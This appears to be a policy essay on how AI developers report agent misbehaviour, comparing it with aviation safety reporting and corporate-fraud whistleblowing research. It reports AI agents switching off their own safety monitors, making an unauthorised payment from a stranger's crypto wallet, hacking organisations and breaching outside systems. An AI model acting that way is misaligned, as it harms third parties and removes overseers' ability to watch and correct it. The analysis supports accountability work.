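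On 16 September OpenAI published such a standard for itself, along with six new cases, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, or had added them to the document for a new model. Such delays do little harm when a model misbehaves entirely inside the company, but they do more when someone outside is affected, because the victim can't fix a vulnerability it doesn't know about.

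Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the company decides whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no deadline, so the cases that matter most to other people could take the longest. If the company does not publish a flagged case, the employee has the same routes as any other insider.

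By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată* (2026). Three of the four newest were discovered only in August or September. In one of these, on 26 June, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something. OpenAI found the payment in September and published the case in October, about 16 weeks after it happened.

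Reporting then seemed to get much faster. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that agents had switched off or weakened monitoring on 3 and 6 October, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Both disclosures met the 12-day target, even counting from the event itself. It is progress that the company volunteered an embarrassing fact within three weeks, but this is weak evidence that reporting got faster overall. A list published on 20 October can include an incident from early October only if the company found it and wrote it up quickly. Any slower cases from the same week would still be missing, so the most recent incidents on such a list will always appear to have been reported quickly.

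### Other developers' reports

Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Anthropic's August risk report, which METR later reviewed, covered misalignment more broadly. OpenAI is not the only company to report late, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

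AI companies were already doing a good deal of voluntary reporting before the summer. METR's May risk report listed 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), 24 of them came from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

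Anthropic reported seven times as many incidents as OpenAI, probably because it had written more down. The difference doesn't show that its models misbehaved seven times as often. If journalists and officials treat a long list as a sign of a dangerous company, the next company will publish a shorter one. A regulator that wants honest reports has to avoid punishing the companies that file the most, which is difficult if it also issues fines.

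### How aviation gets people to report themselves

American aviation has had an answer to this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

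The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. It soon recognised that pilots wouldn't readily admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

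1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA a description of something that went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it, and may call the reporter with questions. If there is an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name.
4. The report can then go into a public database.

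The reporter also gets limited immunity. If she broke a flying rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but won't fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if the violation involved a crime or an accident, or if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years.

| Feature | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reporting by AI developers in late 2026 |
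| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Individuals who saw or made the mistake | Mostly the company |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which can't penalise anyone | In Europe, the AI Office, which also enforces the law; in California, an emergency agency that can pass reports on |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes the reporter's identity | Officials keep the report from the public but know which company sent it |
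| Immunity | The FAA waives penalties for most honest mistakes | None |
| What others can learn | Anyone can search the database | Whatever companies choose to publish, and yearly summaries in California from 2027 |

AI incident reporting lacks nearly all the features that persuade pilots to report their own mistakes. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and this admission later became public through the state's lawsuit against the company. The state was entitled to ask, but lawyers at other developers will probably now advise caution about volunteering such numbers.

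Copying the aviation system exactly would be a mistake, though. A pilot gains nothing from misreading an instrument and could die of it, but a developer that tests agents with weak safeguards may get its product out sooner, so a general pardon would reward carelessness. The protection could instead go to employees who report near misses to an independent body, and to companies only for reporting promptly.

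An anonymised database is also of limited use for exposing a safety gap. Every developer can learn from it that agents tend to misuse a certain kind of service, but the public can't learn that a particular company's statement about its monitoring was false, because the company's name has been removed. California's yearly summaries will have the same weakness, and they won't come with the immunity that makes pilots willing to report.

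### Investigations and new laws

Aviation doesn't rely on self-reporting alone. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates and publishes what it finds.

METR proposed something similar for AI soon after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. Investigators would first establish what the agents did: which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they might have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the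 cause, checking, for instance, whether an earlier stage of training had rewarded the same behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause or only the symptom.

Investigating an incident requires far more access than reading a report does. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete records of the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first. Its own August investigation, which OpenAI confined to one week of the agents' activity, was closer to a narrow investigation.

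Developers may object that this would expose their secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, told the New York Times that inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her comparison is fair on secrecy, but aircraft investigators have decades of agreed methods, and there is no agreed way yet to trace an agent's behaviour to a particular part of its training.

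The same report, carried by The Indian Express, quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, as saying he can't know whether the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented because "reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary". He overlooks California's and Europe's reporting laws, but he is right that no general federal duty exists and that many incidents fall outside those two laws. Subramanyam co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. But the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state reporting rules, and if the act did that and put weaker rules in their place, officials could end up with less information.

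From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in the wiki case if OpenAI was entitled to decide that it wasn't an incident. A broader definition of an incident would help more, such as one covering any case where an agent acts without permission on someone else's system. All the incidents in the table would probably have met that definition, and a company could apply it without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

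Lawmakers would also have to specify what the public sees. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies which facts a company should disclose or publish about models it uses internally. The paper suggests a short public summary, with the sensitive details going to regulators or trusted third parties. Such a summary of the Medicare breach would have needed only the date, the kind of system and the fact that no patient records were involved.

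### What nobody has reported

Even if all 19 published cases were among the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported, the company had voluntarily disclosed less than a quarter of them by mid-October. The true share could be higher, because the two counts may use different definitions and one episode could account for many of the 80. Still, OpenAI gave the larger number because an official with legal powers asked for it.

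That is an argument for official inquiries, but outsiders had already drawn attention to problems. OpenAI began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face incident, and it wrote its reporting framework less than two weeks after Reuters published the researchers' findings about the wiki. It's hard to say how much the company would have looked for, or published, if nobody outside had noticed anything. The record since July is therefore good evidence that developers report more under pressure, but we can't infer much from it about what they would do otherwise.

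Some of the delay also had nothing to do with secrecy. For up to 54 days, apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach, so no whistleblower could have revealed it. More protection for insiders would have helped only in the 29 days after that. To learn of the breach sooner, the company needed better monitoring or a victim that noticed the intruder in its own system.

A list of known incidents can't show how many remain unknown, so a developer with three published cases may have had three or three hundred. Regulators could estimate the total if developers kept the full logs that METR asks for and showed them in confidence to an independent body. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents on their own, and the developer's log already contains six of them. The log is then probably about 60% complete, so if it has 90 entries, the true total is around 150.

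The estimate would be too low if the incidents that outsiders find are also the easiest for the company to find, because both would miss an agent that leaves no trace on a public website. The two discoveries by outside researchers, the wiki and RubyGems, are far too few to try this method. With a few dozen discoveries and access to the logs, an official could tell for the first time whether a developer listed few incidents because its agents behaved well, because its monitoring was poor or because it chose not to publish them.

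## What going public achieves and what it costs

Outside pressure seems to have made OpenAI report more of its agents' misbehaviour after July. Pressure also has drawbacks, and disagreements about going public are often about whether it does more good than harm. Few AI disclosures are old enough to judge by their results, but economists have studied corporate fraud for much longer.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

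Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC, the financial regulator, only 7%. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. They credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

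Employees and journalists exposed about three in ten of these scandals. Their share is probably higher in AI, because analysts, shareholders and auditors watch large listed companies, while few comparable groups watch AI developers' safety work.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud more than legal protection does. In health care, where the law often rewards people who expose fraud against the government, employees uncovered 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection Congress gave employees in 2002 had any effect, though their sample ended two years later. This is discouraging for AI, because California's SB 53 and the Senate bill offer employees protection but no reward.

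Surveys of fraud investigators give tips an even larger role. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and CFO Brew reports that 55% of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips uncovered about 24% of the cases (0.43 × 0.55). But most of these frauds were thefts by staff from employers that wanted to know about them. An employee who reports that her company has misled the public can't count on the same welcome.

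All these figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered. After the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 following the Enron scandal, new auditors, regulators and reporters examined its former clients more closely. According to University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, three times as much fraud came to light at those companies as at others. This implies that normal scrutiny finds at most a third of frauds, since the extra scrutiny may have missed some. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, therefore treat one-third as a generous estimate. Some of the hidden frauds must have had witnesses who kept quiet, and no study of whistleblowers includes those witnesses.

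### What happens to people who speak up

In the 2009 study, 82% of the named employees said their company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. This figure is often quoted, but *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) points out that the sample had only 17 people, so 82% is about 14. The 2021 paper uses a much larger sample, drawn from more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

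More than a third of the employees in these lawsuits said their company had fired them, about 16% reported harassment, and only 21% reported no retaliation. They said companies had opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases. The employees were suing these companies, so they had a reason to describe them harshly.

The long-term effects were milder. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' yearly income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a loss of up to about $6,500, and the gap remained ten years later. The researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where a person lived, so they would have missed losses that didn't make anyone move. A whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than twenty years of such losses. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*,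 a shorter account by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, adds that most of the cost fell on rank-and-file staff and that managers lost little.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57% but helped those of 17% to 30%. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unclear. At least two-thirds of the organisations had faced a whistleblower before, and at least half faced another later, so exposure often didn't reform them. However, most of the organisations were very large, and one with tens of thousands of staff will tend to produce more than one case.

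These studies probably overstate how often people who raise a concern suffer for it. Someone whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to sue and won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous, successful cases.

### Whether paying for tips reduces fraud

Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that already faced similar state reward laws with companies that didn't. After the SEC's programme began, the estimated likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the companies without earlier state laws, relative to the others. According to Chicago Booth, the estimate comes from a score that predicts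 fraud from a company's accounts, so it doesn't count actual frauds.

Dey and colleagues found something similar by studying court decisions that raised the rewards in some parts of the country. Lawsuits there rose by 6.9%, government investigations lasted longer, and a larger share of cases ended in settlement. If higher rewards had mainly attracted false accusations, that share should have fallen.

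Sorting whistleblower tips is expensive. The SEC received about 27,000 in its 2025 financial year, about 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The agency paid more than $60 million to 48 people, mostly for help they had given in earlier years, and turned down 275 others.

Whistleblowers in reward programmes report to officials, usually in confidence, so the programmes' success is evidence for a well-funded official route, not for going to the press. That success also depends on an agency that can fine companies heavily, which AI safety regulators mostly can't do yet.

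### What changed after AI disclosures

The table covers some of the best-known AI disclosures since 2024.

| Disclosure | What followed | Did the disclosure cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic dropped similar ones | Almost certainly at OpenAI, probably at Anthropic |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Whistleblower clauses in SB 53 and the Senate bill | Perhaps in part |
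| Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, July 2024 | Five senators wrote to Altman | Yes, but the SEC has announced no action |
| Shorter safety tests at OpenAI, April 2025 | Questions from Congress | Yes, but no known change to the tests |
| Meta's rules on chatbots and children, August 2025 | Meta revised the rules | Almost certainly |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Altman promised outside evaluators wider access four days later | Unclear |
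| Outside researchers' discovery of OpenAI agents on a German wiki, September 2026 | OpenAI published a reporting framework within two weeks | Probably |
| Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers, September 2026 | No public ruling by mid-November | Nothing to explain |
| METR's comment on Anthropic's "factor of 2", November 2026 | Anthropic said five days later that it had met its threshold | Unclear |

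The clearest success of going public concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo announced his resignation in April 2024 and explained his general worries about safety. Business Insider covered it, but OpenAI changed nothing. On 11 May he disclosed that he had refused to sign the agreement, and on 17 May Vox published its terms. OpenAI contacted him within three hours, and Altman promised the next day not to take anyone's vested shares. OpenAI responded so quickly and so specifically to what he and Vox had revealed that another cause is hard to imagine. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later said the company had been removing similar terms since 1 June, two weeks after the Vox article.

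Even this success is incomplete. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, but only five have publicly confirmed that the company released them. Others may have been released without saying so publicly.

The effect of the open letter is much harder to establish. According to AIWI, the experts who advised California before SB 53 referred to the letter's demands, which is good evidence that it had some influence. But SB 1047, the earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, also contained whistleblower clauses, so SB 53 might have included them anyway. OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its anonymous Integrity Line, which could easily be mistaken for a result of the letter but had opened about two months earlier.

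Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face break-in are both possible causes of Altman's promise to evaluators. KJZZ describes the promise as a response to safety concerns and says the break-in contributed to the resignation. The break-in might have led OpenAI to make the same promise even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. OpenAI was also following Anthropic, which had already moved to give evaluators more access.

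### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

The largest collection of such cases comes from AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers and so has an interest in showing that speaking up works. It found more than 70 cases and has published six with named whistleblowers and sixteen with anonymous ones. It asked the whistleblowers to review the accounts but didn't contact any of the companies. The named cases go back to 2018, and several concern technology other than frontier AI, such as Tesla's driver assistance or Facebook's algorithms.

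AIWI says that all six named cases had some impact on the company, but it counts more public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and almost any prominent news story brings that. Some cases contributed to substantial changes, such as Jack Poulson's resignation from Google, which helped end a censored search engine the company was building for China, and Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla, which helped bring about a recall of two million vehicles. Other changes were modest. After Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, Microsoft updated some safeguards but kept selling the product.

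Frances Haugen's testimony about internal Facebook documents she had disclosed may well have changed the final text of the European Union's Digital Services Act, but it can't be the reason the law exists. The European Commission had proposed the law in December 2020, the year before she spoke out, although AIWI says she influenced its introduction. AIWI is more cautious about Kokotajlo, saying in its newsletter that the direct link between his case and new laws is unknown.

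AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* gives the results of the sixteen anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, which usually reached the public through the press. In only one case did the company clearly correct what insiders had disclosed. In that case, an employee gave Reuters a 200-page document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Most of the other cases led to bad publicity, letters from legislators or investigations.

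Former employees' accounts of weak safeguards on xAI's chatbot Grok probably didn't prompt the French police raid on the company's offices, which AIWI notes came days after the Washington Post published them. Police usually plan such raids for longer than a few days, and AIWI reports in its entry for an earlier leak that a French criminal investigation had already begun. AIWI also miscounts slightly in its summary of the collection, attributing six of the sixteen cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, when the list contains seven and six.

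Many of the sixteen cases, such as the slow progress of OpenAI's Stargate data centres or the departure of xAI's founders, aren't safety gaps. The closest to the constructed case is an April 2025 report in which eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. AIWI says METR corroborated this, but doesn't record any change in how long OpenAI tests its models.

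### The dismissal of January 2026

In October 2025 Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Landymore writes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she said in a statement that The Currency carried.

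Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns and lost her job within weeks of objecting to the launch. They argue that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. One of them founded AIWI, but their point holds whichever account is true. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about people who supported the product. Companies keep such records private, partly to protect the person who complained, so outsiders couldn't confirm OpenAI's account even if it were accurate.

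California's presumption of retaliation may not help her either. The law probably does not cover opposing a lawful product, though it would cover reporting a breach of child-protection law.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Beiermeister went to the press before she lost her job. If OpenAI did punish her for her objections, keeping them inside the company didn't protect her, and her dismissal doesn't show the risk of going public. The studies of retaliation don't isolate that risk either, because they group people who complained to a manager with people who went public.

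### Which costs are documented

Job losses are well documented, although the reasons are usually disputed, as with the three OpenAI researchers dismissed in October. The loss of shares is documented only as a threat. Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, but publicity made OpenAI back down. Those shares were worth about 300 times the yearly income loss that Dey and colleagues measured, so AI employees may have much more to lose than the whistleblowers in earlier research.

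Going public has hurt some people's careers more than others'. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name and still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Two other signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. A former xAI engineer who is suing over his dismissal now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). AI safety researchers are in demand, and some employers in their field admire people who speak out. An office manager or a data worker with the same information might find it much harder to get another job.

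Evaluators' main fear about going public is that developers will stop working with them. This hasn't happened to METR, which has kept working with both OpenAI and Anthropic after criticising them, but the fear is reasonable. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who didn't, and did not gain a significant number of new clients. Developers have also suspended the accounts of independent testers.

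Nobody has measured whether colleagues write less down after a disclosure. The three dismissed researchers warned of a chilling effect at OpenAI, but they blamed the company's response, not the disclosure. A leak can make a company more suspicious of its staff. AIWI cites a report in The Information, based mainly on one anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out who could have seen leaked information. Employees who believe this have good reason to keep their doubts out of writing, whether or not they intend to leak anything.

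There is also little evidence that exposing a safety gap has helped attackers or rivals. None of the disclosures in the table gave away a method. The closest was The Information's article about the design of OpenAI's Astra, and it would be very hard to show that a rival had copied the design because of it. The danger of publishing a working jailbreak or instructions for defeating a biological safeguard is obvious enough that nobody should wait for a documented case.

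### Keeping the benefit at a lower cost

In April, Kokotajlo said he was worried, and nothing changed. In May he revealed a contract term that anyone could check, and the company backed down within a day. The Meta document worked the same way, and neither it nor the contract term contained anything about how to build a model. These are only two cases, and Vox's reporting helped in the first, but they suggest that the useful part of a disclosure is often a specific fact about the company's conduct, which people can state without technical detail.

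Saying only that a gap exists is probably too little, because it gives a reporter nothing to check. A reporter can at least ask the company about a specific fact, such as the session count. But the employee may still lose her job for revealing it, because a company can often guess who knew it.

Giving documents to a regulator protects an employee better than going public and keeps the technical material out of public view, but the results are harder to see. More than two years after whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, the public still doesn't know whether the agency acted. Press coverage had already led OpenAI to promise to drop the worst terms. An official route is the safest for the employee, and it is most likely to work if the agency can demand records and must eventually make a public statement.

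Publishing evidence with narrow redactions suits evaluators best, because they can show readers most of what they found while keeping a training method secret. An employee can't easily do this alone, because she would have to decide which passages are dangerous or secret. A lawyer or an experienced reporter could help her identify secrets, but probably couldn't help her judge a biological hazard.

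If one of the forty sessions had produced a dangerous answer, though, even an employee acting alone could describe the kind of help the model gave without repeating the answer.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a list of all the safety gaps that evaluators find, including those they never publish. For each gap, the evaluator could record whether it told only the developer or also the public, and how many days the developer took to fix it. Researchers could then compare the two groups, much as economists did with software patches. If developers fixed 30% of gaps within 90 days after private notice and 60% after publication, a study would need about 42 gaps in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Evaluators would also have to avoid publishing only the gaps that developers were already ignoring, or publication would look less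 effective than it is.

Studies of retaliation also need a comparison group. Researchers could track everyone who raised a safety concern at a developer, inside or outside the company, and compare them with similar colleagues who didn't, as Dey and colleagues did. They would need the company's records of complaints, dismissals and unsold shares. An independent body could collect these in confidence and publish only totals. Even then, the totals for any one company might cover so few people that readers could identify them.

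New laws could also help answer the question. Berger and Lee could isolate the effect of the SEC's programme because similar rewards already covered some companies but not others. New York's RAISE Act is unlikely to allow the same comparison, because most large developers have their staff in California and will follow both states' rules. A federal reward for tips about AI safety would be easier to study if Congress started with some kinds of violation and added others later.
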